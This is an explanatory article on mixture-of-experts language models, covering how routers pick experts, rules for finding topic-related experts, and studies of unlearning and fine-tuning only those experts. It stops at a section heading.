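# Expert-targeted unlearning and fine-tuning in mixture-of-experts language models

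## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what does unlearning try to do to it?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that processes each token (a word or a fragment of one) with only some of its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, whereas an ordinary, or dense, model uses all of them. It contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore add parameters without increasing the computation per token at the same rate. In *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe it as a three-decade-old technology that came back once researchers made the selection sparse and put it inside large language models.

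Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The data might be private details about a person, a copyrighted book, or material that helps someone build a weapon or break into a computer. In a mixture-of-experts model, it seems possible to do this by finding the experts that handle the topic and changing only those. The same reasoning applies to teaching the model a skill. How well either works depends on how the router assigns text to experts.

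### Inside the layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the weights, about 90% in Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, according to Cai and colleagues. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with $N$ feed-forward networks and puts a router in front of them.

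Let $u$ be the vector that represents a token on arrival. The router holds one row of weights $\theta_i$ for each expert, and multiplying the row by the vector gives that expert's score:

$$z_i = \theta_i^\top u$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the largest shares, runs only those, and adds their weighted outputs to the incoming vector:

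$$h = u + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

Here $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight, which equals $p_i$ in some models and a rescaled $p_i$ in others. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that some models compute the shares with a sigmoid function rather than a softmax. The model selects experts anew for every token in every layer. In a model with 48 such layers and $k = 8$, each token passes through 384 experts.

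During training, a router can come to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest with too little training data. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls this routing collapse. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that is lowest when tokens are spread evenly across experts. For each expert, it multiplies the fraction of tokens the expert receives by the average probability the router assigns to it, then sums the results over all experts. Routing can be even across a mixed batch of text and still be uneven within one subject. For example, a router can send chemistry mostly to one handful of experts and poetry to another while every expert receives a similar number of tokens overall.

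### One token through four experts

The example below uses a token with the vector $u = (1, 2)$, four experts, $k = 2$ and invented router rows.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Softmax share | Weight, not renormalised | Weight, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |

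Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores, so the model runs them and skips experts 2 and 4. Suppose expert 3 outputs (4, 0) and expert 1 outputs (0, 2). Their sum, weighted by the raw shares, is (2.58, 0.47), and adding the incoming vector gives (3.58, 2.47).

The two selected experts' shares add up to 0.881, because the rest went to the experts that were not selected. Renormalising divides each of the two shares by 0.881 so that the weights sum to 1 again, and the layer's output becomes (3.92, 2.54). *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) gives a short proof that this is the same as applying the softmax to the selected scores alone. Here, that gives the higher-scoring expert a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 0.731$. So a paper that applies the softmax after the selection is describing renormalised weights, even if it doesn't use the word.

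The difference looks minor with four experts, but it grows with the number of experts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, the top eight together hold only 0.182 of the total share, according to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), so renormalising multiplies their weights by about 5.5. A trained model does not work properly with the wrong setting. OI reports in *Override Transformers defaults by GGUF defaults*, a change to a widely used software library, that Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models produce "almost completely garbled output" with renormalisation switched off.

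OLMoE, a small open model, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite instead use the raw shares, as *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) describes. That study deleted a quarter or a half of the experts in each model and sent the affected tokens to the remaining experts. In all eight of its comparisons on two-choice tasks, renormalised weights separated right answers from wrong ones less well than weights left at their trained scale. When the user sohampnow asked in *Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?* why OLMoE does not renormalise, the reply was that the team had not tested the choice and had used a software default.

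The convention matters for unlearning because it determines what a changed router can do. Renormalised weights always sum to 1, so the router can only swap experts or shift weight among them. With raw weights, it can also shrink the whole routed contribution, so that the incoming vector passes through nearly unchanged.

### Routed and shared experts

Early designs used a few large experts, often eight, with two selected for each token. Dai and colleagues saw two problems with this design. First, an expert that receives a wide range of tokens has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Second, several experts learn the same common knowledge because it is used in processing all of their tokens.

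Their answer to the first problem was to cut each expert into smaller ones and select proportionally more of them, which leaves the computation unchanged. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. Split each expert in four, choose 8 from 64, and there are about 4.4 billion. For the second problem they set aside $K_s$ shared experts that process every token whatever the router decides:

$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(u) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

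The router now chooses only among the remaining experts, called the routed experts. The shared experts should learn common knowledge, so that the routed experts can specialise.

Developers disagree on whether shared experts are worth including. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design without them, although an earlier Qwen model had four per layer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller model that follows Qwen3's layout, found that adding one slowed inference without measurably improving quality. Shared experts complicate editing experts by topic, because they may hold knowledge of the topic but are used for every topic, whatever the router chooses.

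### Why edit only a few experts?

Expert-targeted unlearning is appealing partly because it can train few parameters. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning method that edits a single expert, trained 0.06% of the parameters of a 14.3-billion-parameter model, or between eight and nine million weights. In the same comparison, LoRA, a standard method that trains only small matrices added throughout a model, needed 0.87%.

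The other attraction is less collateral damage. Frozen experts compute exactly what they did before, so text should come out unchanged if none of its tokens reach the edited expert. If some tokens do reach it, they can also affect later tokens that don't, because attention passes information between tokens.

Both attractions depend on the assumption that knowledge of a topic is stored in the experts to which the router sends that topic. The assumption is plausible, since an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, and specialisation was Dai and colleagues' stated aim. But the router's scores record only which experts process a token, not what each expert contributes. A heavily used expert might be handling punctuation or sentence structure that the topic's texts share. The same fact may also be stored in several routed experts, in the shared experts or in the attention weights, and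 identifying the expert the router uses most would not reveal this. Researchers have several ways of scoring experts for a topic, all of which rely on this assumption to some degree.

### The unlearning objective

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, state the ideal. Split the training data into a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$, and produce a model that behaves as if it had trained on $D_r$ alone. Nobody can compare a large model against that standard directly, because building the comparison model means doing the retraining that unlearning exists to avoid. In practice the forget set is a sample of text about the target, the retain set is a sample of unrelated text, and researchers minimise a weighted sum, which Zhuang and colleagues write as

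$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights under training. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model drifts or gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much retained ability counts against forgetting.

Neither term refers to where knowledge is stored. In a mixture-of-experts model, the forget loss can fall either because the experts have changed or because the router now sends the same queries to different experts, a change called an expert selection shift.

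Most of the methods in later sections add to one of four base methods, all first developed on dense models. Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to a text $x$, and $L(\theta; D)$ is the ordinary training loss, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(x)$ over a data set $D$.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$\ell_f = -L(\theta; D_f), \qquad \lambda = 0$$

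This loss has no lower bound, because the model can always make the forget text less likely. Without a retain term, nothing stops the updates from ruining the model's other abilities.

Gradient difference adds the missing term, ordinary training on the retain set:

$$-L(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, L(\theta; D_r)$$

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the forget text as a worse answer with no better one beside it. With $\pi_0$ for the original model,

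$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \log\!\left[ 1 + \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)} \right)^{\beta} \right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the factor shrinks. Zhuang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$, which makes it shrink late. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ covers a whole passage of 500 tokens, each token must on average become about nine times less likely before the factor falls to one half. Until then the method stays fairly close to gradient ascent, and much of the protection comes from the retain term ($\lambda = 1$ in their runs).

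Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and acts on the vectors inside the model. Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer, $a_0(x)$ those of the original model, $r$ a fixed random direction of length 1 and $c$ a large constant:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \lVert a_\theta(x) - c\,r \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \lVert a_\theta(x) - a_0(x) \rVert^2$$

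On forget text, the method pushes the activations towards a large meaningless vector, so that later layers receive little usable information. On retain text, it keeps the activations where they were. The method needs tuning by hand. Zhuang and colleagues found that the published settings for mixture-of-experts models failed to unlearn on either of their two main models. They instead edited the experts in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, and set $c$ to 3,000 for one model and 30,000 for the other.

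### What the tests measure

WMDP is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers report a model's accuracy on these questions after unlearning, called the forget accuracy. Lower is better, down to the 25% expected from guessing. Zhuang and colleagues used only the cybersecurity questions, and their models scored low even before unlearning, with 41.9% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 38.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy could fall only about 17 and 13 points before reaching 25%, so a five-point gap between two methods is about a third of that range. Because Zhuang and colleagues ran each experiment once, small gaps are hard to trust.

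RWKU tests knowledge about 200 famous people. Zhuang and colleagues took 100 of them as targets and used Wikipedia text about them as the forget set. The model then fills in blanks and answers short questions, and the score is the share of the reference answer's words that reappear in the output in the same order. The ideal score after unlearning is zero, but gibberish also scores zero, so the score means little without a measure of what the model can still do.

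MUSE covers copyrighted text from books and news. Its tests include whether the model can still continue a passage word for word and answer questions about the content. The model has to learn the text by fine-tuning before it can unlearn it. Zhuang and colleagues left MUSE out because mixture-of-experts models can be unstable in training, and this extra step would make the result harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues did test the removal of copyrighted text.

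MMLU measures utility, the general ability that unlearning should preserve. Its four-option questions cover school, university and professional subjects, and chance is again 25%. Before unlearning, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 59.8% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 55.5% in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. A model that ends near 25% on both WMDP and MMLU has lost its general ability along with the hazardous knowledge.

### How large are the models?

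Zhuang and colleagues worked mainly on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a few runs on the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Zhu and colleagues used models with 14.3 billion and 30 billion parameters, the sizes of Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures below for Qwen1.5-MoE, a 2024 model, come from its developer, Qwen. Those for DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). *Assembly of Experts* (2025) is the source for Mixtral's parameter counts and for the figures on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger open model.

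| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Selected | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 19% | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 15% | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% | 128 | 8 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 | none |
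| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% | 256 | 8 | yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds of a trillion parameters, 22 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B and 47 times as many as Qwen1.5-MoE. It is also sparser, using 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, while Qwen1.5-MoE uses 4 of 60. Its router therefore has many more idle experts to choose from, and knowledge of a topic could be spread across more of them. Either difference could change the effects of targeted editing, and results from the small models do not show in which direction. Zhuang and colleagues say they left out DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, because of the computation it would require.

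## How are the experts tied to a skill or topic found?

To choose experts for editing, researchers run text on the topic through the original model and record which experts the router picks. This helps only if the router sends the topic's tokens to some experts much more often than others. Zhuang and colleagues tested for this concentration in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose router picks 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token. With even routing, each expert would process about 9% of the tokens. On text from the WMDP forget set, about six to nine experts in each layer handled most of the tokens, and the rest were lightly used.

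Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, 2024) found similar concentration in the same model on six tasks, including maths, legal judgments and translation from Cherokee. For each task, they listed the six most used experts in each layer. Two separate samples from the same task shared nearly all six experts, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

Other models separate topics less cleanly. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) compared the sets of experts that different kinds of text use most. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average, and a language and a task by 0.19. In Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, two languages overlapped by 0.49, and a language and a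 capability such as maths or coding by 0.40. The comparison is rough because the test texts differed, but it suggests that the experts a topic uses most in Command A+ are also used heavily for other topics.

### Selection rules

The simplest measure is the activation frequency, the share of tokens for which the router selects an expert. For expert $i$ in layer $l$, over $T$ tokens of text,

$$f_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \in S_t^{(l)} \right]$$

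where $S_t^{(l)}$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$, and the bracket counts 1 if the expert is in the set and 0 if not. Wang and colleagues average this text by text and divide it by $k$, so that the values in a layer sum to 1.

Frequency ignores how much weight the router gives the expert once it has selected it. The affinity score includes the weight:

$$w_i^{(l)}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{t \in x} g_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad a_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} w_i^{(l)}(x)$$

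The first formula averages the expert's weight $g$ over the $|x|$ tokens of one text, counting zero wherever the router did not select the expert. The second averages the results over all texts in the set $D$, so each text counts equally, whatever its length.

An expert with a small weight could still contribute a lot if its output is large. Zhuang and colleagues therefore compared rankings by weight and by weighted output in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The rank correlation was 1.0, so they kept the simpler score. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found weaker correlations in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 0.56 to 0.74 across the experts in a layer. Ranking by weight alone may therefore not work equally well in every model.

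Once the experts have scores, a second rule decides how many to edit. SEUF takes the single expert with the highest affinity score in the whole model. Wang and colleagues' method, expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), works layer by layer. It goes down the ranking in each layer until the chosen experts $E^{(l)}$ hold a set fraction $p$ of the total score:

$$\sum_{i \in E^{(l)}} R_i^{(l)} \geq p$$

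The score $R$ can be either the affinity, or the frequency divided by $k$. Wang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.1 for affinity and 0.2 for frequency, which selected an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task. In models that use raw router shares, the affinity scores in a layer sum to less than 1, so $p$ must be read as a fraction of their total.

TRACE, an unlearning method that Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, propose, looks for outliers. It pools the activation frequencies of all experts in all layers, finds the first and third quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and selects every expert whose frequency reaches

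$$\tau = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The number of target experts then depends on the data, and a layer with even routing may contribute none.

Xie and colleagues justify using frequency by where training acts. An expert receives a gradient, the signal that changes its weights, only from tokens that pass through it. Under gradient difference, the gradient for an expert is

$$-f^{\text{forget}} \, \bar{g}^{\,\text{forget}} + \lambda \, f^{\text{retain}} \, \bar{g}^{\,\text{retain}}$$

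where each $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient from the tokens that reach the expert. A high frequency on the forget set therefore means strong pressure to forget, wherever the knowledge is stored. If the retain set rarely uses the same expert, the retain loss does little to protect it.

None of these rules checks whether the expert is just as busy on everything else. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses a rule that does. It subtracts an expert's frequency on baseline text from its frequency on the topic, and selects the expert if the difference exceeds a threshold, set at 0.3 for Qwen3:

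$$f_i^{\text{topic}} - f_i^{\text{baseline}} > \tau$$

### The rules applied to twelve invented experts

In an example model with two layers of six experts, $k = 2$ and renormalised weights, the frequencies in each layer sum to 2 and the affinity scores sum to 1.

| Layer | Expert | Frequency on topic | Affinity on topic | Frequency on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
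| 1 | B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | D | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | E | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1 | F | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | G | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | H | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 2 | I | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2 | J | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2 | K | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2 | L | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The example uses $p = 0.5$ because, with only six experts in a layer, a single expert would pass Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1. For TRACE, the quartiles are 0.175 and 0.35, so the outlier threshold is 0.6125.

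| Rule | Experts chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest frequency in the model | A |
| Highest affinity in the model (SEUF) | B |
| Half of the affinity in each layer (ESFT) | A, B, G, H, I |
| Frequency outliers across all layers (TRACE) | A, B |
| Frequency more than 0.3 above ordinary text | B, J |

Expert A processes more of the topic's tokens than B, but the router gives its output less weight. A also processes almost as large a share of ordinary text, so it probably has a general function, and editing it would risk damaging the model's other abilities. Expert J processes almost no tokens outside the topic, but only the comparison with ordinary text identifies it.

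The cumulative rule takes three experts from layer 2, where routing on the topic is nearly even, and only two from layer 1, where routing is concentrated. It therefore edits the most experts in the layers where their usage on the topic's text differs least.

### How much text does the choice need?

Wang and colleagues drew two independent samples of each task and compared the top six experts per layer. Once each sample reached about 131,000 tokens, the two lists were nearly the same for every task. Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar check on subsets of the WMDP forget set, each about 100,000 tokens. The top-six lists from two subsets overlapped by 0.87, so roughly one expert in eight differed between them. They overlapped with the list from the full set by 0.94 and 0.85. This check covers the top six experts, but SEUF edits only the first.

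Xie and colleagues list small forget sets as a limitation of TRACE, because they give noisy routing statistics. A request to remove one person's details, for example, might come with only a few pages of text. If an expert's true routing frequency is 30%, an estimate from 500 independent tokens has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points for 100,000 tokens. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Experts with similar scores could easily swap ranks as a result.

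### Do the chosen experts work better than random ones?

Zhuang and colleagues tested this by running SEUF with RMU on either the top-affinity expert or a random one. In the table, lower WMDP and RWKU scores after unlearning mean more forgetting, and utility is MMLU accuracy.

| Test and model | Score before | Score after, chosen expert | Score after, random expert | Utility, chosen expert | Utility, random expert |
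|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, Qwen1.5-MoE | 41.9% | 25.4% | 35.1% | 53.5% | 59.5% |
| WMDP, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| RWKU, Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.4% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| RWKU, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.8% | 1.3% | 11.8% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

The choice of expert clearly mattered on Qwen1.5-MoE. Editing the random expert left WMDP accuracy 10 points above chance, while editing the chosen expert brought it down to chance and lowered utility by 6 points. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, editing the random expert reduced WMDP accuracy slightly more than editing the chosen one, but left utility 2.4 points lower. Editing the chosen expert reduced the score more in both RWKU tests, but editing the random one still removed half of the original score on Qwen1.5-MoE and over three-quarters on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

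Editing a randomly chosen expert removed a surprising amount of knowledge about particular people. RMU may be part of the reason, because its large random vector could disrupt later layers even if only some tokens pass through the edited expert. SEUF also trains the router to keep its target expert active. If the random control kept that part of the training objective, the random expert would have become heavily used during training. Each figure comes from one run, so the control on DeepSeek-V2-Lite tested only one of 1,664 routed experts. Repeating it with several randomly chosen experts would show how much the result varies.

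Results for fine-tuning are similar. Wang and colleagues replaced the experts ESFT had selected with the same number of random ones. Average task scores fell by 2.8 points when the original experts had been chosen by frequency and by 4.4 when they had been chosen by affinity. More than half of each drop came from Cherokee translation, and on a few tasks the random experts did slightly better.

Zhuang and colleagues also took the highest-affinity expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked these experts by affinity, and unlearned RWKU knowledge using one expert at a time. They compared utility at about the same level of forgetting. Utility was 54.9% with the top-ranked expert, which had an affinity of 0.211, and 54.4% with an expert at 0.094, but it fell to 42.6% at 0.084 and to 23.6%, below chance, at 0.062.

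Higher affinity therefore went with less damage, but almost all of the difference was at the bottom of the ranking. The experts also came from different layers, so the layer could be the cause. Because each expert was the busiest in its layer, the comparison does not show whether a busy expert is a better target than a less busy one in the same layer.

### Does heavy use mean that the expert stores the knowledge?

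An expert can be selected often for a topic because of the words the topic uses. Wang and colleagues marked which tokens in their task data went to the experts selected most often. In maths, these tokens were mainly digits such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, and in legal judgments they included the words for "plaintiff" and "defendant". An expert that processes digits will score highly on maths text whether or not it stores any mathematical knowledge.

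Finding out what an expert contributes requires intervening on it, for example by switching it off and measuring what changes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a test with the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", in which disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert therefore affects that prediction, but one prompt is not enough to tell whether it matters more for medicine than for other subjects.

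Engmann and colleagues tested whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They scored experts by activation frequency, average weight when selected, output size and variability of activations. At each of 200 token positions in a layer, they ranked the experts active there, then compared the loss after removing the top-ranked expert with the loss after removing the bottom-ranked one. Across 60 combinations of score, layer and model, they found no case in which the higher-ranked expert reliably mattered more.

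They argue that the method could have detected a real effect, because it found one when they ranked experts by the weight the router gave them on that particular token. That effect, in OLMoE's last layer, was 0.231 standard deviations. But they dismissed a nearly identical effect of 0.222, for variability of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE, because a second statistical test did not confirm it ($p = 0.036$, against a corrected threshold of 0.0025). The same test did not confirm the effect they accepted either ($p = 0.019$, against a corrected threshold of 0.01), which weakens their argument that the method was sensitive enough.

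Redundancy is a more convincing explanation for the null result. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in six of OLMoE's layers. This raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in every layer but the last, which makes the correct next token about 8% less likely. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, which makes the correct token about 35% less likely, and most of the damage fell on a minority of tokens. If a layer can lose nearly all its active experts with so little effect, removing one will rarely show which of them mattered.

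The audit used general Wikipedia text, so affinity measured on WMDP text may still find experts that matter for WMDP questions. It also tested frequency and average weight separately, whereas the affinity score combines them.

Salomone and colleagues ran a test closer to what unlearning needs. For each of six categories (maths, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they chose the 16 experts most over-represented in Command A+'s routing on that kind of text. They fixed these choices before any intervention, then blocked the router from selecting those experts. A group passed if blocking it harmed its own category clearly more than blocking 16 random experts did, and if no other category was harmed more than a third as much as its own.

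For five of the six groups, blocking the group harmed its own category more than blocking random experts did, so the routing statistics had found experts that mattered. Only the Arabic group also passed the second condition under a strict statistical standard. Blocking it made the correct next token in Arabic text about six times less likely on average, with much smaller effects on other languages. The Spanish group passed on one set of texts but was borderline on another, where blocking it also harmed Arabic.

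Blocking the code group's experts made the text of programming problems much harder for the model to predict but did not change the number of problems it solved. The test had only 60 problems, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, the result shows why an unlearning study should test the ability to be removed as well as the model's predictions of text on the topic.

Salomone and colleagues seem to have identified experts by number and blocked the same numbers in every layer, which may have made the groups look less specialised than they are. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 30 in the next, so this method would mix specialised experts with unrelated ones.

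The design includes most of what a causal test of a target expert needs: a random comparison, a measure of harm to other topics, a second set of texts and a second measure. It would also help to choose random experts that process about as many tokens as the target. Most experts process few tokens on any given topic, so a heavily used expert may have a larger effect than a random one simply because it processes more tokens.

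Researchers can also select experts by causal effect from the start. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain" experts, which a subject activates, from "driver" experts, which have a strong causal effect on the output. Across three models, adjusting the weights of the domain experts raised accuracy by an average of 2.08%, compared with 3.00% for the driver experts.

Even a clear causal effect does not show that an expert stores a fact. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the preference for "Virginia" over a wrong answer, "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding noise to the words naming the subject. Then they restored a single expert's contribution from the run without noise, keeping the router's choices fixed.

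In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 restored about half as much of the preference as the whole layer. The same expert's contribution from a different fact restored none of it, so the effect was specific to the fact. In Mixtral 8x7B, the expert selected in the same way restored less than the other active expert in its layer, and only the pair stood out from other pairs.

Lu and colleagues caution that these effects do not show where the knowledge is stored. Layer 44 is close to the end of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers, so the expert there may be converting information from earlier layers into the right word. Showing that the expert stores the fact would require evidence that the fact stays missing when other experts process the query and returns when only the original expert is restored.

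## Can a skill be taught by training only a few experts?

Researchers used expert selection to teach skills before they used it to remove them. In 2024, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) to adapt a model to one task with fewer computing resources. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it performed nearly as well as training the whole model, though part of that success does not depend on which experts it trains.

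### The procedure

ESFT first scores the routed experts on a small random sample of the task's training data, then selects the top-ranked ones in each layer using the cumulative rule already described. It trains all the weights of the selected experts on the task data and freezes everything else, including the other routed experts, the shared experts, the router and the attention weights.

The list of experts to train stays fixed throughout training, but the router can still send a token to any expert, frozen or not. With the frequency threshold at 0.2, the selected experts account for only about a fifth of the router's choices on the task's text, and frozen experts account for the rest. The router's weights are also frozen, but its choices in later layers may change because the trained experts alter the vectors that reach it.

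### Results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Wang and colleagues tested six tasks. The model could already do two of them, maths and coding, to some degree. The other four were narrow tasks that it did badly: turning household commands into structured data, summarising customer-service calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee into English. To leave room for improvement, the researchers started from a version of the model whose instruction training had excluded maths and code.

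They compared ESFT with full fine-tuning, which updates all 15.7 billion parameters, and with LoRA. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. A 2,048 by 768 matrix, the size used in Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, has about 1.6 million weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains 22,528 weights instead. ESFT does not limit the rank of the change to the experts it trains, but it leaves all other weights unchanged.

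Wang and colleagues added rank-8 LoRA to nearly every matrix in the model. They ran each method for up to 500 training steps on equal amounts of task data and general instruction data. GPT-4 scored the summaries, judgments and translations. They measured general ability as the average score on seven tests, including MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ESFT by affinity | ESFT by frequency |
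|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 19.6 | 23.4 | 20.6 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 55.9 | 66.4 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 42.1 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| Code (MBPP) | 44.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Household commands | 16.8 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| Call summaries | 58.6 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Legal judgments | 17.1 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 45.7 |
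| Cherokee translation | 14.5 | 38.4 | 23.1 | 35.2 | 36.2 |
| **Task average** | 33.6 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| **General ability** | 62.4 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| Training time (minutes) | – | 28.5 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Storage for trained weights | – | 28.6 GB | less than ESFT | 3.20 GB | 2.57 GB |

ESFT by affinity scored less than a point below full fine-tuning on the task average and more than five points above LoRA. It also lost less general ability than either. Most of the improvement came from the narrow tasks, and no method improved the model's coding much.

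ESFT trained an average of 3% to 23% of the 66 experts in each layer, depending on the task and the scoring rule. Maths and translation needed the fewest. When experts were selected by frequency, ESFT trained an average of 1.4 billion parameters, 9% of the model. ESFT used about 90% less storage and 27% to 31% less training time than full fine-tuning. Because it changes few weights, it is also practical to run many adapted versions over one base model. *ExpertWeave* (2025) describes a serving system built for ESFT that does this. LoRA trained faster and used even less storage, so the case for ESFT over LoRA depends on how well the resulting model performs.

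About half of ESFT's five-point lead over LoRA came from the mixed training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on task data alone, LoRA's task average rose to 47.1, while ESFT scored 49.7 with experts selected by affinity and 50.0 with experts selected by frequency. LoRA then matched ESFT on household commands and trailed mainly in maths and translation. However, LoRA's general ability fell to 55.0, while both versions of ESFT stayed just over 62, almost the same as before training. ESFT's more robust advantage in these experiments was therefore in preserving other abilities.

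ESFT also preserved skills outside the training data better than full fine-tuning or LoRA did. After training on the four narrow tasks alone, the model's average on the maths and coding tests fell from 40.5 to 31.5 with full fine-tuning and to 28.1 with LoRA, but stayed just below 40 with ESFT.

Rank 8 is fairly low, which could have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues tested this on maths by raising the rank in steps to 512, beyond which LoRA would train more parameters than full fine-tuning. ESFT outperformed LoRA at every rank tested.

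### How much depends on choosing the right experts?

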